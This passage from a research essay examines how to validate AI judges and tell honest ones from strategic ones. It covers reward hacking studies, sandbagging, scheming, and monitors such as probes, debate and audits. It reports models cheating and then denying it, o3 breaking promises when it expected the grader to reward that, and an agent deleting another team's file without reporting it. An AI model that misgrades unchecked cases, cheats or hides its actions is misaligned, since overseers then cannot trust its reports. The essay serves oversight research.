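If the precise-instruction pairs had been the uncheckable ones, the developer would have seen only the 87.6% accuracy on the other pairs. Assuming the judge was equally accurate on the missing pairs would have overstated its accuracy by about 8 points overall and 50 points on the missing pairs. The worst-case range, from 73.7% to 89.6%, would have contained the true overall figure, but it is too wide to show whether the judge was good enough.

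Developers can guard against this by sampling each group separately. Fifty labels drawn from all 1,000 items in the earlier example would include only about ten hard ones, too few to measure accuracy on them. But they can only do this for groups they have thought to record, and a judge may be weak on a type of case that nobody has separated from the rest.

### When the error pattern changes

All these corrections assume that the judge makes the same kinds of error on unlabelled items as on labelled ones. Even an honest judge can break this assumption by grading a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and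 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores could produce the wrong ranking with high confidence. The remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each model, which requires new labels for each one.

A strategic judge could change its errors on purpose, but random checks limit how far this distorts the average. Prediction-powered inference works even for such a judge if the developer draws the items to label at random after the judge has graded the whole batch, and if people can label every item drawn. Drawing the items afterward keeps the judge from knowing which grades people will check.

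That protection covers only the batch the sample came from. Suppose the developer stops labelling to save money and keeps subtracting the 6 points measured earlier. If the judge becomes 20 points too generous, its pass rate rises from 70% to 84%, and the developer reports 78% when the true rate is still 64%. The rise might look suspicious, but it could also mean that the work had improved.

The judge could avoid leaving even that clue by passing 500 more bad answers and failing 500 more good ones. Its pass rate would stay at 70% and the corrected average would still be right, even though another 1,000 grades would be false. The correction estimates an average, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to believe the judge about a particular safety argument.

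Uncheckable cases have never had labels. A developer who applies a correction from checkable cases to them assumes that the judge errs in the same way on both. A good validation score can't support that assumption if a careful strategic judge would have earned the same score.

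## Does good judging on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

If honesty were a general trait of a model, developers could reasonably assume that a judge behaves the same way on checkable and uncheckable cases. This is plausible because the same network grades both arithmetic and safety arguments. If training has taught it to report what it believes about arithmetic, it may well have learned to do the same for everything else.

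The earlier calculation with a likelihood ratio of 1 assumed that every dishonest judge was careful to grade checkable cases correctly. If honesty is a general trait, few dishonest judges would do this, because a habit of giving false grades would show up on checkable cases too. Suppose 80% of the judges that would misgrade uncheckable cases would also misgrade enough checkable ones for people to notice, and people would wrongly suspect 5% of honest judges. A clean record is then 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely from an honest judge as from a dishonest one, and it lowers a 10% chance of dishonesty to 2.3%. If people would notice only 20% of the dishonest judges, the ratio is about 1.2 and the chance falls only to 8.6%.

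The strength of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on how well a model's conduct on checkable cases predicts its conduct elsewhere. Researchers first studied whether skill carries over from easy questions to hard ones, and more recently whether cheating carries over from one task to another.

### Strong students of weak teachers

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the person. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called this its ceiling. Their measure was

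performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, as a human simulator copies a person, would also score 60% and recover none of it.

In nearly every setting the student beat its teacher, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

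| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
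| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Fine-tuning the student without labels first |

Reward modelling is the task most like judging, because a reward model predicts which of several replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as rewards in training. If the weak teacher matched people's preferences 60% of the time and the ceiling was 70%, a student that recovered a tenth of the gap would match them only 61% of the time.

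Even a perfect result on that task would be weak evidence of honesty, because the "correct" labels were human preferences, which a human simulator would match.

The language benchmarks provide more evidence about simulation. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. If a teacher is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 75, they share at least 15 wrong answers. But larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. That counts against the idea that a more capable model will simulate its supervisor more faithfully.

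Burns and colleagues give two good reasons not to rely on this result. Large models may be bad at imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. The students were also trained on a great deal of human writing, which already included examples of the level of performance that the experiment tried to bring out, whereas future models will have no human-written examples of superhuman answers to learn from.

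The most successful remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it could also reinforce mistakes the student was confident about.

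*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds implying that the weak teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated on new examples, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. People who supervise research they barely understand would often be poorly calibrated, since they may not know which of their verdicts to doubt.

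### Easy lessons for hard questions

A developer who validates a judge usually has reliable labels for easy cases and none for hard ones, rather than unreliable labels for everything. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested that situation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They split four sets of questions with known answers by difficulty, each in several ways. The table gives one split for each set.

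| Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, mathematics and science | High school | College |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | Combine one or two facts | Combine four or five facts |
| GSM8k, arithmetic word problems | Two or three steps | Six to eleven steps |

In the main experiment they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70b, an open-weight model. The examples were either all easy or all hard, and the test questions were all hard. They compared the results with the model's score when it had no examples at all:

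supervision gap recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. On ARC and MMLU they worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results, except on the word problems, where easy examples worked less well.

Hase and colleagues think the examples prompted the model to use knowledge it already had. They suggest the examples may encourage the model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, which would not depend on the subject or the difficulty. If so, this is the best technical support for treating honesty as a general trait, because a model that had learned to answer truthfully on easy questions would also do so on hard ones.

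The transfer was weaker when the examples were much easier than the test questions. When Hase and colleagues tested the model on college science, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. They also couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions during its original training, so some of its correct answers may have come from memory.

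Easy data also had a practical advantage. When people mislabelled 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy examples led to better results on hard questions than training on the hard examples. A developer training a judge may therefore do better with reliable labels on easy questions than with less reliable labels on hard ones.

But a model can recover most of the gap and still be inaccurate. Suppose it gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones. The easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap, but the model still gets 42% of the questions wrong. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder on every measure of difficulty they used. Recovering most of the gap is encouraging for training models to handle hard cases, but it gives a developer no reason to expect a judge's 97% accuracy on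 easy cases to hold on hard ones.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applies the same idea to an evaluator. People first supervise the evaluator on easy problems, where the paper assumes their labels are good. The evaluator then scores attempts at harder problems, either to pick the best one or to supply rewards for training. The paper reports that this improves performance on the harder problems without human supervision on them. This result is more encouraging for AI judges than the 10% that Burns and colleagues found for reward models, and the quality of the labels may explain part of the difference.

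All of these experiments used models that are now far behind the best. Repeating them with a current model would be less informative, because it can answer most of these questions without any examples. If it scored 93% with no examples and 94% with hard ones, half a point of random error would change the recovered share of that one-point gap by 50 percentage points. Burns and colleagues already found that their largest models often did about as well with five examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. As models need less help to show what they can do, the question about a judge is increasingly whether it will honestly report its best answer.

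### Somebody always had the answers

In all these experiments, the researchers kept the answers to the hard questions out of the model's training and then used them to score it. The questions were hard for a small model or a third-grader, but they all had known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable answers, such as unsolved scientific problems.

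The models also had no reason to behave differently on the hard questions, since nothing depended on their answers and nobody had rewarded them for being accurate only where people could check. A strategic judge would answer a college physics question as well as it could, because the question has an answer key and is therefore checkable. The experiments are good evidence about competence, some evidence about simulation, and almost no evidence about strategic grading.

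A better experiment of the same type would have the same problem. To test whether good judging carries over to a hard task, someone has to grade the hard task, and if they can, the task was checkable.

A developer could instead extrapolate. Suppose a judge is right on 97%, 95%, 93% and 91% of cases at four increasing levels of difficulty, and checking the fourth takes a team of specialists a month. The trend suggests 89% at a fifth level that nobody can check. That is a sensible guess for an honest judge, though the decline could steepen. But a strategic judge could produce the same four figures. The extrapolation assumes that nothing important changes when people can no longer check the answers, but a strategic judge's incentives change then.

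Even choosing a training method requires correct answers to hard cases. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. They also found that students often improved for a while and then got worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but they call this cheating because finding that moment required the correct labels. A developer with only uncheckable cases couldn't tell when to stop, or whether rewarding the model's confidence had helped.

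### Does cheating spread?

Newer research examines whether a model that learns one kind of dishonesty becomes dishonest more widely. If it does, a clean record on checkable cases is stronger evidence of honesty, because a dishonest judge would find it harder to confine its dishonesty to cases nobody can check. Most of this work is on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

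There is decent evidence that cheating spreads from mild cases to serious ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on fairly harmless cheating also made them cheat when that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The post presents this as some evidence of such spread, and notes that the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed to the result.

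The strength of the link seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning, cheating spread from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Because cheating spreads more easily in the GPT-OSS models, a clean record on one set of problems is better evidence of how they behave on the rest.

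However, researchers taught the models in these experiments to cheat, so the results don't show that rewarding honesty on cases people can check produces honesty on cases they can't.

A model's surroundings can matter as much as its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated. On a new problem where agents could see no earlier submissions, 70% of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat still cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

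Vaid's agents solved problems and did not grade them, but the result raises a concern about how judges are validated. Developers usually validate a judge by itself, one item at a time. If they then deploy it where it can read other agents' work and verdicts, they are relying on it in conditions they never tested.

Honest behaviour can also depend on what a model expects its grader to reward. In most training, the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that tries to follow the developer's intentions looks just like one that tries only to raise its score. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体, describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying.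 The other learned the reverse.

Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, in a task they could finish only by editing it. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly did what it expected the grader to reward and went against what it believed the leaders wanted.

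o3 is an old model by now, and its successors may behave differently. But a developer who had watched only the second copy would have seen a model that kept its promises 91% of the time and might have called it honest. A validation set puts a judge in much the same position as that second copy, because accurate answers are what the graders reward.

### Recognising cheating and refraining from it

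A model can also be a good judge of honesty without being honest. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed they knew users wouldn't want them. They could have correctly identified this cheating in someone else's work and still done it themselves.

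More recent models have the same gap. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found an AI judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems. A developer could validate such a judge on hundreds of clear cases of cheating and learn only that it can recognize cheating.

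### The December 2026 results

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than other models. Their figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

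The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
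| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan calls these ordinary tasks, though some coverage, including *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), described them as complex. The comparison is also mainly between developers, so it doesn't show how much each developer's models have improved.

The title of Cawley's article makes a reasonable inference from bad behaviour. A model that cheats in half its runs on ordinary tasks is plainly willing to cheat, so there is little reason to trust it on important ones. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted on important ones. A model might rarely cheat in these scenarios because it is honest, because it recognises them as tests, or because its training penalised these particular cheats. Twenty-five scenarios could also easily miss a model that cheats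 only when the stakes are unusually high.

Another set of tests shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. On a benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat, which peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it a coding task that had exploitable flaws but that nobody had designed as a trap, and raised the target score so that it was hard to reach honestly. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

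If that is right, Fable 5.2's good record on the tempting tasks predicts its behavior on other tasks of that kind, but little else. However, one coding task is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish that models with low rates are only pretending to be honest. The GPT-6.2 models' rates of about 1% are still more reassuring than rates of 50% would have been. As the trait calculation at the start of this section shows, a clean record is some evidence of honesty if dishonest models have any tendency to slip, and the models at the bottom of the table show that some models slip constantly.

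Measuring cheating raises the same difficulty as measuring accuracy. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni's benchmark instead plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect automatically whether an AI takes them. The resulting count is reliable but covers only the planted cheats.

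### Which research could people hand over?

How much this matters depends on what people want the judge to grade. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, they check whether a number went up, such as a model's benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they check whether an experiment is sound, a prediction comes true or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have to rely almost entirely on thinking about it.

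Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker record with conceptual research. Since a lot of alignment research is experimental, he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He would then use the automated researchers to improve the tools for evaluating the rest, including experiments on how models generalise from tasks people can evaluate well to tasks they can't. If the models aren't scheming, meaning deliberately working against people to gain power, he thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful even if researchers understand little about how the models work internally.

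There are good reasons to expect good judging on easy cases to carry over to hard ones. A judge that is merely overconfident or too agreeable will probably have the same faults on cases people can't check as on cases they can, and thousands of careful experiments on checkable cases could reveal how those faults change with difficulty. For example, they could show that a judge gets more generous as arguments get longer, without people having to grade every conceptual argument.

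Carlsmith accepts that if models are scheming, success at automating physics would be a poor guide to automating alignment research, because the models might sabotage research or sandbag more in some fields than in others. People would then need to evaluate the models' work more strictly than they would to catch honest mistakes. The last step of his plan is also difficult because, however good the experiments are, someone has to decide whether their results apply to work that nobody can check, and that decision is closer to conceptual research than to normal science.

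Correlated errors make the handover riskier even if no model is scheming. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field would lose that safeguard if copies of one model did most of its research and other copies reviewed it. People also cannot easily separate out the doubtful judgements and check only those. A model that writes code for an experiment has a clear task, but it also decides which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention, and a slight bias in those choices could affect the whole project.

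Optimists reasonably reply that most such choices make little difference to the result. They add that people will probably still review the important findings for some time, and can change a model's instructions if they notice it repeating a mistake. A model that only has to match human researchers also doesn't need to generalise very far, because experienced researchers can supply examples and feedback on the actual work.

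That last answer is the strongest because it makes the cases people use to teach the judge more like the cases they care about. It works as long as the researchers' own judgement is good, which it isn't on the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

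## What tests would tell an honest judge from a strategic one?

A test can distinguish two judges only on cases they would grade differently. A human simulator departs from an honest judge where people would reach the wrong conclusion, so exposing it requires correct grades that don't come from ordinary human opinion. To expose a strategic judge, which gives false grades when it expects them to go undetected, we have to check cases that it thinks nobody can check.

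### Experts who know more than the overseer

Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in 2021 as a way to study how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, which used answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with a language model while answering exam questions from MMLU. Participants alone and the model alone each got 57% right, while participants using the model got 75%. On questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult, participants scored 49% alone and 77% with the model.

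This is weaker evidence than it looked that people can get the truth out of an unreliable model by questioning it well. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model while working alone, which left only four people per task. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

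Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gain on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The arithmetic fits surprisingly well. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the others would score 57%. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score

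0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.755

which is almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, but it means that people could have got this result without catching the model in a single mistake.

The transcripts support the same conclusion. On the exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, while those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. However, hard questions could have caused both the longer conversations and the mistakes. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the story questions, where participants had no prior knowledge to use.

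A strategic judge would easily deceive people who used this approach, because they would trust its answers to the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people could check a model's answers by researching them online. They gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and about 20 minutes to research each one. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants ended up right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to look up, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as well as its right ones, though the increase was smaller for the wrong ones. Some participants believed the model in part because they found no evidence against its answer.

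*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions in which experts marked the mistakes. For 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and experts revised 165 of these solutions to try to make the mistakes fool a non-expert with internet access. A judge that had learned to grade like a non-expert would pass many of these solutions, while an honest and able judge would reject them.

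Testers can also ask the judge where the first mistake is, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. On a ten-step solution, a judge that rejected half of all work at random and then named a random step would find the mistake only 5% of the time. This question is useful because a model can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. On the programming problems in *FindTheFlaws*, reviewers found faults in 323 of 648 explanations that GPT-4 wrote in support of the correct conclusion.

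Expert labels can also be unreliable. Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical questions, taking a median of 29 minutes per question, and on 97 of them neither chose the official answer. The researchers had mostly selected questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the official answer, which is a good way to find both hard questions and wrong answer keys. A judge that simulated experts would also pass all these tests, as would a strategic judge that recognised that the questions had known answers.

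### Results that nobody knows yet

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by asking about events that haven't happened yet. They could ask a judge whether a proposed training method will make a model more honest, record its answer, and then run the experiment. If most experts guess wrong on 15 of 40 such experiments, a perfect simulator of expert opinion would be right on 25. A judge that was right on 34 would almost certainly be using something other than expert opinion.

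An honest judge may know no more than the experts, though, and would then also get about 25 right. The test is even weaker against a strategic judge, which can expect people to run the experiment and so has a reason to answer truthfully.

A formal proof can settle a claim without an experiment. Someone writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had slight doubts about the proof. Volunteers in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment finished checking it in Lean in July 2022, so nobody needs an honest judge to confirm it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because the program would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

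A developer could also use proofs to test a judge, by having it grade mathematics papers that nobody had formalised and then paying to formalise some of them. Any paper that experts had misjudged would help to show whether the judge merely shares their opinions. But this tests the judge only on mathematics, while an argument that a new model is safe depends on claims about how the model will behave, which aren't theorems.

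### Checks the judge can't foresee

To catch a strategic judge, people have to check some of the cases it thinks it can safely misgrade. The most practical way is the expensive random audit described earlier, in which specialists settle a few hard cases drawn after the judge has graded the whole batch. The specialists should reach their own answer before they see the judge's grade, because doing research often made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

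Honest judges also get hard cases wrong, so it helps to compare cases where the judge has an apparent stake with similar cases where it has none. Suppose specialists settle 100 safety arguments about models from the judge's own developer and 100 about other developers' models. If the judge is wrong on 25 of the first group and 10 of the second, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If it is wrong on 15 and 10, the gap is only about 1.1. The comparison would therefore probably miss a judge that misgraded an extra one in 20 of the cases where it had an apparent stake, even though settling all 200 cases would take 200 working days at a day per case.

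A large gap wouldn't prove that the judge was strategic either, because an honest judge may prefer work that resembles its own. The developer could then announce a much higher audit rate and see whether the gap closed.

Developers can also keep a judge's old grades and recheck them when someone invents a better way to check them. The judge can't easily tell which of today's uncheckable cases will become checkable in two years, though a patient strategic judge might grade with later checks in mind.

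Audits still can't reach a case that nobody can settle at any price.

### Catching a judge in a contradiction

Some tests don't require anyone to know the correct grade. For example, a judge that prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A has made at least one mistake.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) reports a contradiction of this kind in judges that check whether a response breaks any rules. In one case, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and that it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this response against a rule about regulated advice by itself, but found none when it checked the response against 57 rules that included that one.

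Every model tested contradicted itself more often as the list grew, and in nearly all of these contradictions the judge was more lenient with the longer list. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

A contradiction between two verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong. The single-rule verdict on melatonin looks right, but checking rules separately can also make a judge too strict. If a judge wrongly found a violation 1% of the time on each rule, and these errors were independent, it would flag 44% of the responses that break none of the 57 rules.

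*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes logical consistency as a substitute for human labels. It reports that consistency is a strong proxy for accuracy, and that human graders are quite inconsistent. But the link between consistency and accuracy in ordinary judges may not hold for a judge that is trying to mislead people.

Passing a consistency test shows only that a judge's verdicts could all be true together. A human simulator that says the fake diamond in the SmartVault is real will also say that nobody has stolen the diamond. These answers are consistent, but both are false. A strategic judge could add a point to every paper that favoured its own successor, and its rankings would never contradict each other because it would apply the same biased standard throughout.

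Still, lying consistently takes some care, especially for a judge that can't remember what it said before. Bowman and colleagues' participants exploited this by asking the model about each answer option in a separate conversation. A developer could do the same with a safety argument, asking about the whole argument in one session and about each step in others. This might catch a judge that improvised a new excuse each time, but not one that followed a fixed rule. Training a judge to be more consistent would make the test less useful, because even a dishonest judge would contradict itself less.

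### Comparing different judges

Developers can also look for disagreements between judges. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how these can prove that a judge falls short of a required standard, even if nobody knows the answers. Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers right or wrong, and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is mistaken on each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes. At least one judge must therefore have made 15 or more, which makes it at most 85% accurate. If the developer requires 90% accuracy, at least one judge has certainly failed.

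The alarm doesn't show which judge is bad or why it makes mistakes. It also doesn't go off when the judges agree on everything, even if both are wrong.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to estimate which answers are wrong. The second model reads the first model's answer, and the researchers measure how improbable it finds each token, or piece of text:

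surprise = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the second model gave to each token. If an answer has two tokens, to which the second model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. If it gave both 0.9, the surprise is only 1.1.

On MMLU, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It is most useful when the first model is confident and wrong. In one pairing of equally large models from different developers, surprise had an AUROC of 0.90, while the first model's own uncertainty was no better than guessing. The improvement was smaller on arithmetic problems. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and surprise may be lower between larger models, given the earlier evidence that accurate frontier models share mistakes.

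A second model can help expose a strategic judge if it is good enough to grade the work and doesn't share the judge's aims. It is less useful against a human simulator, because another model trained on human writing and human feedback may also give the answer a human would give.

### Letting models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. Proponents hope that false claims are easier to refute than to defend. One model could defend a judge's grade while another attacked it, so a person would have to examine only the point in dispute.

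*FindTheFlaws* cites early experiments in which debate produced more accurate verdicts than hearing one model argue for a randomly chosen side. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because the lone model argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public test with human judges in which a method like debate beat letting a frontier model choose an answer and argue for it. In their own preliminary experiment, people who read a short argument for each side scored 73%, no better than the 75% the model scored by itself.

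Debate may also push an honest model towards an answer it can defend rather than the one it believes. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of guessing the next word in a document. A model may have good statistical reasons for its guess but no way to explain them, and a worse guess may be easier to justify. The same could happen with a research judgement that depends on long experience.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, make a different criticism, which applies even if debate always produces the right verdict. They study debates in which one model sets out a long computation step by step, its opponent can object to any step, and the checker examines only the disputed step. This lets a weak checker verify a computation it could never carry out itself. But the debater has some freedom in what it reports, and can use that freedom to pursue a hidden aim without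 losing the debate.

Suppose six true findings support a favourable grade, and any three are enough to justify it. Of the 20 possible sets of three, the debater could choose the one that also makes people trust its developer, while saying only true things. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that tiny biases in each report can add up over a long debate. They propose checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but requires more work from the checker. Their result is theoretical and doesn't establish that current models use this strategy. But it means a model can win debates honestly, in the narrow sense of supporting correct verdicts, and still have aims of its own.

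### Reading the judge's internal activity

If people could read what a judge believes, they could compare it with the grade it gives. Probes, the simple classifiers used in the sandbagging contest, are the main attempt to read those beliefs.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on easy questions still work on hard ones when the model answers falsely. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". For example, a model accepts 56 as the sum of 31 and 25 when the name is Alice, but accepts only 66 when it is Bob, because it has learned to accept only sums whose first digit is one too high.

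They trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Even when a model gave false answers, a probe could recover much of the truth from the model's internal activity, on questions harder than any the probe was trained on.

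This is encouraging, but the probe has the same problem as the reporter in the vault. On Alice's easy questions, the correct answer, the model's answer and the answer an informed person would give are all the same, so a probe could learn to detect any of them. Bob's questions separate the correct answer from the model's answer, but not from the answer an informed person would give. A probe that detects what the model thinks an informed person would say could therefore pass the test and still be fooled by a convincing fake diamond.

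Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which flags internal activity unlike that on a trusted set of easy examples. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly responding to the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on held-out names. Detection got worse on most tasks, often much worse, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

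*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the problem of fooled human graders. It introduces four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. The measurements are always right on a trusted set of easy examples, but on a harder set they sometimes all give a false "yes". A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones without seeing the correct labels for the harder set.

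One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A robber's code can remove the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, while other code makes the vault report that it still contains a diamond. In another, the measurements are tests of a program. A function meant to add two numbers might double the first, which passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The results varied widely. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true labels. On stories about an AI system that might fake its profits, the best technique, which was still far from perfect, trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. None of the techniques did much to close the gap on program correctness, the dataset most like ordinary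 grading. Roger and colleagues used old models that had trouble predicting the test results at all, so a current model might do better.

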